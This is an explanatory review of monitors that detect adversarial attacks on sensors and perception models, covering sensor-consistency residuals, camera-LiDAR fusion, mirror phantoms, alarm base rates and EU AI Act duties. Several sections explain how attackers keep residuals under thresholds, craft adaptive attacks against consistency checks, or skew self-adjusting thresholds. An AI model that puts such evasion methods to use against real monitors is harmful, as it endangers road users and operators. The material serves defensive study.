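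The defender's expectations also contain errors, so the monitor's threshold must be high enough to allow for them. Rani and Franceschetti proved that, with high probability, their monitor detects a long enough attack without false alarms. This guarantee holds only if the smallest mismatch caused by the attacker's errors is more than twice the largest that the defender's own errors could cause. An attacker who interferes only half the time halves the average mismatch, which makes this condition harder to meet.

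To keep the advantage, the defender's experience must grow in proportion to the time the attacker spends watching. No monitor can improve on this proportional growth, but the amount of experience needed can still be very large. It depends on *γ*, the weight the defender gives to a reward one step later, through the factor (1+*γ*)²/(1−*γ*)³. Rani and Franceschetti confirmed the pattern in a simulated random walk with 11 positions and *γ* = 0.4. At *γ* = 0.9, the factor is about 400 times as large as at 0.4.

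The best possible test requires knowing what the attack will look like, which defenders rarely do. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) describes the usual substitute, the generalised likelihood ratio test. This test finds which of a range of possible attacks best fits the readings and compares its fit with that of normal operation. Searching through many possible attacks makes it more likely that one will fit clean readings by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Real monitors will therefore usually need more observations than the limit suggests.

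A defender can make attacks harder by adding small secret variations to the commands and checking that the readings respond to them. Rani and Franceschetti describe this as a countermeasure to replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back old recordings. The check would not expose a perfect illusory attack whose simulation receives the same commands, because the false readings would respond correctly. But someone standing next to the cart would see the pole leaning the wrong way, and a sensor the attacker does not control would record it.

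## Agreement between sensors and between tasks

A sensor that the attacker does not control helps detect an attack only if a monitor compares its readings with those of other sensors. A factory may measure the temperature of a tank in several places, and a car may measure the distance to an obstacle with both a camera and a laser. Because such readings describe the same thing, a monitor can predict one from the rest. It raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings, exceeds a threshold. To avoid the alarm, an attacker has to keep the readings consistent with each other, even if each false reading would look normal to an operator.

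### Predicting each reading from the others

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the condition that an attacker must meet at every monitored sensor *s*:

$$|y_s-f_s(y_{-s})|\le\tau_s$$

Here *y_s* is the reading the monitor receives from sensor *s*, *y₋ₛ* stands for the readings of all the other sensors, *f_s* is a prediction rule learned from normal operation, and *τ_s* is the threshold. Each reading also helps predict the others, so a false reading from one sensor can set off the alarm at a sensor the attacker never touched.

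Suppose three thermometers, A, B and C, measure the same tank. The true temperature is 50 degrees, the monitor predicts each reading as the mean of the other two, and every threshold is 2. The attacker wants A to read as high as possible without triggering an alarm.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Readings of A, B and C | Residuals | Largest shift of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 50, 50 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
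| A and B | 52.67, 51.33, 50 | 2, 0, 2 | 2.67 |
| A, B and C | 80, 80, 80, for example | 0, 0, 0 | No limit |

Controlling B helps the attacker because a higher reading there makes A look more plausible, but it also raises the prediction for C, which still reads 50. If the attacker shifts A by *a* and B by *b*, the monitor raises no alarm at A only if *a* − *b*/2 ≤ 2, and none at C only if (*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ 2. Together, these conditions give *a* ≤ 2.67. If the attacker also controls C, all three readings can rise together while every residual stays at zero. If 80 degrees is also a normal temperature for the tank, the KL divergence between true and false readings can be zero, and the monitor can then do no better than chance.

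Adding sensors does not change this. With ten thermometers and the same rule, an attacker who controls nine can shift one of them by at most 3.6 degrees, while an attacker who controls all ten has no limit. Independence between sensors therefore matters more than their number. Three thermometers offer more protection than ten if the attacker cannot reach one of the three but has tapped a cable that carries all ten readings.

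An alarm also does not show which sensor is wrong. If the attacker raised A and B to 60 degrees, their residuals would each be 5 and C's would be 10. A system that ignored the sensor with the largest residual would then ignore C, the only correct one.

### Attacks on a simulated chemical plant

In a real plant, the attacker may be able to alter only a limited number of sensors and has to choose which. Ghafouri and colleagues proved that finding the best choice is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This gives the defender little protection, because the proof uses specially constructed prediction rules and an attacker does not need the best possible attack. Standard optimisation software can solve the problem for linear prediction rules. For neural networks, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly replaced the network with a linear approximation, took a small step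 and checked the result against the real network.

Attacks that falsify sensor readings were tested on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control settings. Five of the sensors are critical for safety, including the one for reactor pressure. In one simulation without a monitor to evade, false readings led the plant's controller to raise the pressure above the safe limit of 3,000 kilopascals within about two hours.

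Ghafouri and colleagues studied a monitor that predicted each critical reading from 36 other sensors and nine control signals. For these predictions, they compared a linear rule, a neural network and the average of the two. The neural network predicted normal readings more accurately than the linear rule, but it often let an attacker with full knowledge shift the critical readings further.

The defender can improve the monitor by redistributing false alarms among the sensors. The level in the product stripper, a column that purifies the product, was the easiest reading to falsify, and the reactor temperature was the hardest. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the threshold for the most exposed sensor, raised it for the least exposed one, and repeated this as the attacker adapted. This greatly reduced the largest undetected shift while keeping total false alarms about the same.

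### One object in front of two sensors

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Sensor fusion merges the two kinds of data into one estimate of what is around the car. Engineers long regarded fusion as a general defence because they assumed an attacker could not mislead every sensor at once.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single physical object could escape detection by a self-driving car that uses both sensors. A sticker changes an object's appearance but hardly affects LiDAR, whereas shape determines both where the laser pulses reflect and how the object looks to the camera. Cao and colleagues optimised the shape of ordinary-looking objects so that the car's software would fail to detect them.

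The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with three types of object and the fusion methods of two open-source driving systems. In simulation, a car running one of these systems, Baidu's Apollo, hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software. A user study found that the objects did not stand out from a driver's viewpoint, so the attack also met the requirement of escaping human perception.

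The camera and LiDAR work on different physical principles, but the same object was in front of both. A monitor that compared their outputs would have found that both indicated a clear road. Their agreement is good evidence only against attacks that affect just one of the sensors. Adding a third kind of sensor does not necessarily help, since later researchers misled camera, LiDAR and radar with one object, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

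Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. They also found a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors.

### When extra data does not act as a check

Fusion can fail even if the attacker reaches only one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, corrupting only one sensor's data at a time. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera images severely degraded performance. By contrast, in the three systems that estimate distance, false radar targets raised the average depth error by no more than 2.5%.

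Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mainly on the camera and often discard radar readings that conflict with it. This limits the harm from false radar data but also lets a corrupted camera image override a correct radar reading.

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with LiDAR. They simulated attacks on recordings of real drives, either adding a false vehicle to the LiDAR data or removing a real one. The table shows results for four of the nine detectors they tested, with the densest stationary false vehicles and the widest removal attack.

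| Detector | Data it uses | Detected the false vehicle | Missed the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One LiDAR scan | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | One LiDAR scan and camera images | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four LiDAR scans | 45% | 59% |
| PTT | 32 LiDAR scans | 50% | 50% |

Earlier scans helped detectors recover vehicles that the attacker had removed, but the detectors that used these scans also accepted more false vehicles. Camera images did not prevent false detections either, even though the attack left the images unchanged. LoGoNet, CenterPoint-4f and PTT use their extra data to find more objects, and none treats a conflict in the data as a warning.

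Zhang and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Developers often paste copied vehicles into training scenes as extra examples, which may teach a detector to accept objects that appear suddenly. When Zhang and colleagues gave one detector a memory of which places should be occupied, it missed fewer real vehicles in all six removal tests, mostly by a small margin. But it accepted more false vehicles in five of the six tests with added vehicles.

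### Checking readings against motion and geometry

To help decide which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from past data and the car's own movement, then trusting the sensor whose reading is closer to the prediction. They have not tested this.

*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) describes a defence built for a small test car. It compares the distance measured by a depth camera with the LiDAR distance. If the residual is below a lower threshold, the car uses the camera reading unchanged. If it is above an upper threshold, the car uses a corrected distance based on a forecast from recent readings. Between the two thresholds, the car mixes the camera reading with the corrected distance.

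Tsai and colleagues trained the correction to be consistent with the car's motion. For example, if the car travels at 2 metres per second and takes 50 readings per second, the distance to a stop sign straight ahead should shrink by 4 centimetres between readings. Under the strongest simulated corruption of the camera data, the defence had a typical error of 0.323, compared with 0.498 for the best of five general forecasting methods.

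As with a single thermometer, an attacker can still shift the camera reading by any amount that keeps the residual below the lower threshold. An object that misled the camera and LiDAR in the same way would not trigger the correction.

Comparisons between sensors also depend on timing. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced the accuracy of 3D object detection by 88.5%. Each sensor's data was genuine, but the camera and LiDAR data came from different moments.

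Genuine, undelayed reflections can also mislead LiDAR. If a roadside mirror reflects the laser pulses towards a real vehicle, the sensor measures their travel time correctly but calculates the vehicle's position as if they had travelled in a straight line, which places a phantom vehicle behind the mirror. The mirror can be in plain view as long as it doesn't look suspicious to people.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier defences that look for physically inconsistent LiDAR data. Two missed all 191 phantoms in recordings of a real car, and the third could not separate phantoms from genuine vehicles. These defences look for traces of injected laser signals, which a mirror does not produce.

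MirrorGuard checks whether a reflection would explain the sensor data. It looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors and for objects that appear behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the sensor cannot have detected such an object directly. The object should also look unusually dark, because the light loses energy at the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. MirrorGuard combines this evidence over at least four scans before it removes the phantom object.

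On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's data points, and 98.30% of the points it removed belonged to reflections. In simulation, a car without MirrorGuard stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs, while a car with it never stopped. At one mirror angle, a following car hit the undefended car from behind every time.

MirrorGuard has limits that an informed attacker could look for. It covers only flat, stationary mirrors that are large enough for the sensor to recognise as a surface. In simulation, the share of points it removed fell from 98.7% to 81.6% when the phantom was made about twice as bright. At 35 km/h, it missed two phantoms that appeared in only three scans. A thermal camera could provide more independent evidence, because a phantom gives off no heat, but the camera would add hardware and work less well in rain or hot surroundings.

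### Agreement between tasks

A monitor can also check for disagreement when there is only one camera, because driving software often analyses the same image in several ways. Object detection draws a box around each object, while instance segmentation marks the pixels that belong to it. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) built a monitor that compares the two.

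A box and a marked object match if they have the same label and overlap by at least half. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a match and the share of marked objects with a match. With ten boxes, eight marked objects and seven matches, the shares are 0.7 and 0.875, and the score is 0.78. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is too low.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 road photographs, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. When the attacker targeted only one model in a pair, the AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best. They then tried a joint attack on both models, and an adaptive attack that also rewarded similar outputs. The table gives accuracy as mean average precision, a standard measure with a maximum of 100.

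| Attack | Accuracy of detection | Accuracy of segmentation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The joint attack made both models fail, but in different ways, so the score was still low. The adaptive attack raised the score to 0.52 and did almost as much damage. Even when Chen and colleagues gave nearly all the weight to similar outputs, the AUC fell only to 0.95.

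A stronger attack may well exist. The adaptive attack compared the models' preliminary proposals, while the monitor scores their final answers. It also left both models almost useless, so an attacker could accept less damage in return for more agreement. Chen and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar architectures, because ordinary attacks fool both but produce different errors. However, similar models might be easier to fool in the same way. The accuracy figures in the table match a pair whose image-processing networks differ, so they do not show how well a recommended pair would resist the adaptive attack.

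Because the score covers the whole image, it could hide a small but dangerous change. If both models find the same 20 objects and an attacker makes one of them, a pedestrian, disappear from object detection only, the score falls from 1 to 0.97, which is still above the average for clean images. Chen and colleagues report that their monitor caught a printed patch that hid traffic signs, but their AUC figures come from attacks that disrupted the whole image.

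Smaller perturbations, which people are more likely to miss, were also harder for this monitor to detect, although they did less damage. Both models also depend on the same camera. If a printed picture or an infrared pattern makes them recognise the same wrong object, their answers will agree.

### Finding the weakest combinations

A system with many sensors has too many possible combinations for a defender to test them all thoroughly. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, rank the combinations by how much evidence an attacker would have to reveal for each unit of harm:

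$$\Gamma=\min_{b\,:\;u\cdot b=1}\|J\,b\|_2$$

Here *b* is the attacker's change to the sensors they control, *u·b* is its approximate effect on the decision that matters, and *Jb* is its approximate effect on the monitor's residuals. A small *Γ* means that the attacker can do harm while barely changing the residuals, and the monitor has a blind spot if *Γ* is zero.

The same monitor can protect one decision but not another. In the thermometer example, if the decision depends on A, *Γ* is 1.22 for an attacker who controls only A, 1.06 for one who controls A and B, and zero for one who controls all three thermometers. But if the decision depends on the difference between A and B, *Γ* is 1.06 even for an attacker who controls all three, because raising every reading equally does not change the difference.

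Chebolu and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, where models predicted the condition of four components. Each case they examined paired one component with one to four channels under the attacker's control. One monitor flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel, with a false positive rate of 3.18%, yet it had a blind spot in 64.7% of the cases. A monitor that kept all 85 residual values instead of eight had no blind spots in these cases.

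An attacker can exploit directions that the monitor detects poorly, as well as its blind spots. Attacks based on *Γ* made a model report a component as healthier than it was in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, depending on the data split. Attacks designed only to avoid the alarm had this effect in 5.1% to 7.3% of cases. The attacks based on *Γ* also set off more alarms, typically in 49% of cases compared with 37%, but on four of the five data splits they more often caused harm without an alarm.

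Chebolu and colleagues tested the ranking on 680 new cases, 94 of which allowed a successful undetected attack. Checking the ten cases with the lowest *Γ* typically found four of the 94, while ten random checks found none. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the sensors influence the decision, also found four. The first 100 checks found 15 in *Γ* order and 13 in random order, so the ranking is mainly useful when a defender can check only a few cases. *Γ* also describes only small changes near normal operation, and it predicted the harm from larger attacks poorly across different conditions.

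*Γ* can also show where another sensor would help, because an independent check can never lower it. In a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources, six combinations of sources had harmful blind spots. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the number to two, and adding a check on the planted area removed them all, provided the attacker could not also falsify the checks.

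## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and the role of people

A monitor that does well in a laboratory test can still be unusable in operation, because nearly all of the inputs it receives are clean. SRNet, the steganalysis network that Bonnet and colleagues used as a monitor, detected 93.3% of the photographs from their baseline attack at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose that an online service used a monitor with these error rates and that one input in 100,000 was an attack. For every 100,000 inputs, the monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms and catch 0.933 attacks on average, or about 5,360 false alarms for each true one. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, the general formula is

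$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 18.7 (0.933 divided by 0.05), but attacks are so rare that the alarm is still almost certainly false. Detecting every attack would hardly help, since there would still be 5,000 false alarms for each true one. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. The table assumes that the monitor detects 93.3% of attacks at each false positive rate, although in practice it would miss more attacks at a higher threshold. The last column is for a camera that takes ten images a second.

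| False positive rate | False alarms per true alarm | False alarms per hour of video |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,360 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1,072 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 107 | 36 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 3.6 |
| 0.001% | 1.1 | 0.36 |

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.001%, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 independent clean images without a single false alarm. Bonnet and colleagues kept only 1,000 photographs for testing. The infrared colour monitor of Kühr and colleagues flagged two of about 27,000 clean images. At ten images a second, that rate would mean two or three false alarms an hour, but only if the few scenes in the test were typical of real roads.

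A monitor raises fewer false alarms for each true one if something else first narrows down the inputs. Among the 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector marked as uncertain, one in 46 was adversarial. A monitor with SRNet's error rates that checked only those pages would raise 2.4 false alarms for each true one. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because clean inputs that confuse the model can also look abnormal to a monitor, as Miller and colleagues found. The monitor would also never receive attacks that the model confidently misclassified.

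### Several alarms in a row

A camera can reduce false alarms by warning only after several images in a row have exceeded the threshold. If errors in successive images were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Even if the rule required five alarms in a row, an attacked road sign that stayed in view for three seconds, or 30 images, would have a chance above 99.9% of triggering the warning, assuming that each image independently had a 93.3% chance of causing an alarm.

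But errors tend to repeat in neighbouring images, because a tenth of a second later the camera sees almost the same scene, with the same low sun or unusual shop sign that caused the first false alarm. Suppose that, after one false alarm, the next image has a 90% chance of causing another. The overall false positive rate can still be 5%, but the 1,800 false alarms an hour come in about 180 runs averaging ten images each.

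| Alarms in a row before a warning | False warnings per hour, independent errors | False warnings per hour, 90% chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 |

Waiting for five alarms in a row nearly eliminates false warnings if errors are independent, but removes only about a third of them if errors are clustered. To get down to one false warning an hour with clustered errors, the monitor would have to wait for about 50 alarms in a row, which takes five seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. The monitor would also miss most attacks if missed images were independent, because only 3% of 50-image sequences would contain no miss. A rule that adds up scores, such as CUSUM, can handle an occasional miss, but it also gives false warnings if it treats clustered errors as independent evidence.

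Missed attacks can also cluster, since a perturbation that passes the monitor in one image will often pass in the next. More images help most when they add new evidence, such as when the car has moved and its camera records the sign from another angle. Designers should report the false positive rate per image and also the number of false warnings per hour on long recordings of normal use, which reflects how false warnings cluster.

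### Responding to an alarm

The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how it responds to each alarm. A response is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the alarm is true, exceeds the cost of responding. With 5,360 false alarms for each true one, the harm has to be more than 5,000 times the cost.

Rejecting a flagged input often does little harm. Miller and colleagues give the example of biometric access control, which turns away anyone who looks too unusual because letting in an impostor is much worse than refusing a genuine user. Rejection also gives the attacker little information about the model. If the attacker sent the input, rejecting it harms nobody else. But if the attacker intercepted an honest user's image, the user gets no answer, so the system should ask for a new image, preferably by a different route.

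Slowing down or stopping makes sense only where it is safe. Miller and colleagues suggest putting a voice-controlled machine into a sleep mode in which it can do no damage. An unnecessary stop in traffic is dangerous, as the rear-end collisions in Bouferroum and colleagues' simulations showed. Slowing down slightly is less risky and gives the camera more images of the sign before the car has to respond.

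Switching to another sensor takes no human time, so a system could do it after every alarm. The second sensor has to be good enough to use alone, at least for a short time, and the attack must not affect it too. A camera with an infrared filter could check a sign that looks magenta to an unfiltered camera, but it would not help against a printed adversarial sign.

Asking a person takes the most labor of any response. At 1,800 false alarms an hour and ten seconds each, one camera would keep five people busy full time. Because the attacker has designed the perturbation so that people will miss it, a reviewer asked whether an image looks altered may well dismiss a true alarm. It is better to ask the reviewer what the image shows. If the reviewer answers "stop sign" and the model has classified it as "speed limit", the disagreement exposes the error even though the reviewer can't see the perturbation.

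A system can use these responses in sequence. A car might check a second sensor after any alarm, slow down if the two sensors disagree, and stop or call an operator only if the disagreement lasts.

### Attackers who want an alarm

An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose. If a gate stays shut or a car stops after every alarm, the attacker can disable the service without fooling the model. The attacker then needs the anomaly score to exceed the threshold *τ* instead of staying below it, and the model's answer doesn't matter. This is usually much easier than a hidden attack, because a crude perturbation that any monitor would catch is enough. The attacker may still want people to overlook the perturbation, so that they blame the monitor for a false alarm.

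Triggering a monitor's alarms on purpose fits the category that the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) calls an "availability breakdown", which is deliberate interference that keeps others from getting timely and reliable access to a system. NIST names three ways to cause one: corrupting the training data, corrupting the model, and sending inputs that use up energy or time. Triggering alarms would be a fourth. There seems to be no public record of a confirmed attack of this kind on an input monitor, so the size of the risk is a matter of judgement.

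A lower threshold makes it harder for an attack to stay hidden but easier for an attacker to trigger alarms deliberately. Repeated alarms can also help a later hidden attack if the operator loses patience and raises the threshold or switches the monitor off. An attacker can similarly raise the threshold of a monitor that adjusts itself. Suppose the monitor always flags the 5% of recent inputs with the highest scores, and an attacker supplies 4% of the inputs, all with extreme scores. Only about 1% of the clean inputs now exceed the threshold, instead of 5%, so a hidden perturbation can score higher without being flagged. Setting the threshold from a fixed, trusted set of clean inputs avoids this.

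The best protection against alarms that attackers trigger on purpose is a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. For example, if an alarm blocks an account, an attacker who can alter someone else's images can lock that person out. Operators can also look for patterns in where alarms occur. If many cars raise an alarm at the same junction, someone can inspect the road signs there.

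### Whether anybody is watching

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs to hide from people. Borji (2022) argued in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that in automated systems there is "no point in assuming imperceptibility". Nobody can check every input to a system that runs at scale, and an attacker can wait until no one is looking. A face verification service that processes millions of images would lose its purpose if a person had to inspect each one. Borji suspects that invisible perturbations get so much attention because it feels wrong for a model to fail when the scene looks almost the same to us. He thinks errors from visible changes matter just as much and may be more common.

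Two cases of fraud against identity checks, neither involving imperceptible perturbations, support his view. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

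Borji argues that a defender can't rely on somebody noticing a visible change and reporting it. But nobody has to notice the change during the attack. People can remove a defaced sign the next day, and investigators can examine a recording months later. ID.me found those 80,000 attempts, and prosecutors found the man with the wigs. If a passer-by reports a visible sticker after one day, it misleads one day's traffic, while a hidden one that lasts a month misleads about 30 times as much. Some attacks also reach the model only through an unsuspecting person, who would stop a perturbation they noticed.

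Borji's argument is strongest for an unattended camera at a door. Nobody sees the visitor, so the attacker can wear a disguise or hold up a printed pattern. The lack of an observer also weakens the monitor. In the earlier example with two directions, the third monitor worked only because people would have noticed the larger move needed to evade it. Investigators may still trace the attacker from the recording, but only after the door has opened.

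In a car with driver assistance, the driver can notice either the tampering or the model's mistake. A driver who sees an ordinary stop sign knows that the car should brake, and can brake if it doesn't. A hidden perturbation therefore harms an attentive driver less than a bag over the sign, which hides the sign from both the driver and the car. The perturbation is more dangerous if the driver has come to trust the system and looks away. A driverless car lacks this check, although other road users can still report a damaged sign. Because of such reports, an attacker who needs an altered sign to work for weeks has to make the change hard to notice, while a single attempt on an empty road at night can be quite visible.

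Whether an attack on a voice assistant must escape human notice depends on who is in the room. If the room is empty, an attacker with a loudspeaker may be able to play an ordinary spoken command without any perturbation. If the owner is at home, they may hear the command and cancel it. This possibility motivated Dompteur's tests of whether listeners could hear attacks. In AudioHijack, the attacker relies on the user to submit the recording, so the attack has to get past a person every time.

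Borji is right that a model should also withstand visible changes, and that a defender should not count on people who may be absent. But his conclusion goes too far for attacks that must last or that depend on a user's cooperation. A designer could test a monitor twice, first with the distortion limited to what the people present would accept and then without that limit, to measure how much of the protection depends on those people.

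### Guidance and law

In its taxonomy, which is guidance and not law, NIST is cautious about monitors. It describes detecting attacks on a model as an ongoing challenge, and notes that early detection would let an operator act before the model leaks information or does something harmful. It says detection is equivalent to robust classification, a stronger claim than the theorem by Tramèr that it cites. It also cites a proof that abnormal inputs cannot be reliably detected where they overlap with normal ones. Input monitors are not among the three kinds of defence it lists as having proved most resilient. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft outline for adapting its general security controls to predictive AI.

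The EU's AI Act addresses detection in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, security measures for these systems must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no minimum true positive rate or maximum false positive rate. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify whether these should count a monitor's false alarms.

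The wording of Article 15 covers both visible and invisible perturbations, as Borji would want. The article also requires resilience to ordinary faults, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial causes of wrong outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. An alarm often cannot show which kind of cause triggered it, so a safe fallback has to work for both.

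These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts most systems in use before these dates unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

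Article 15 would not cover all three of the examples above. A camera that identifies people at a distance can count as high-risk under Annex III, but the annex excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as in Borji's example. Motor vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, and the Act leaves most requirements for such products to sector-specific laws. An ordinary voice assistant would probably not be high-risk.

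More detail should come from standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks. It also covers acceptance criteria and what testers should assume the attacker knows, two points on which many published tests of monitors have been weak. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's listing, shows that the public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026. Providers who follow a standard that the Commission has formally listed can presume that they meet the matching part of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reported on 2 December 2026 that the first such standard covers quality management under Article 17, not the security requirements of Article 15.
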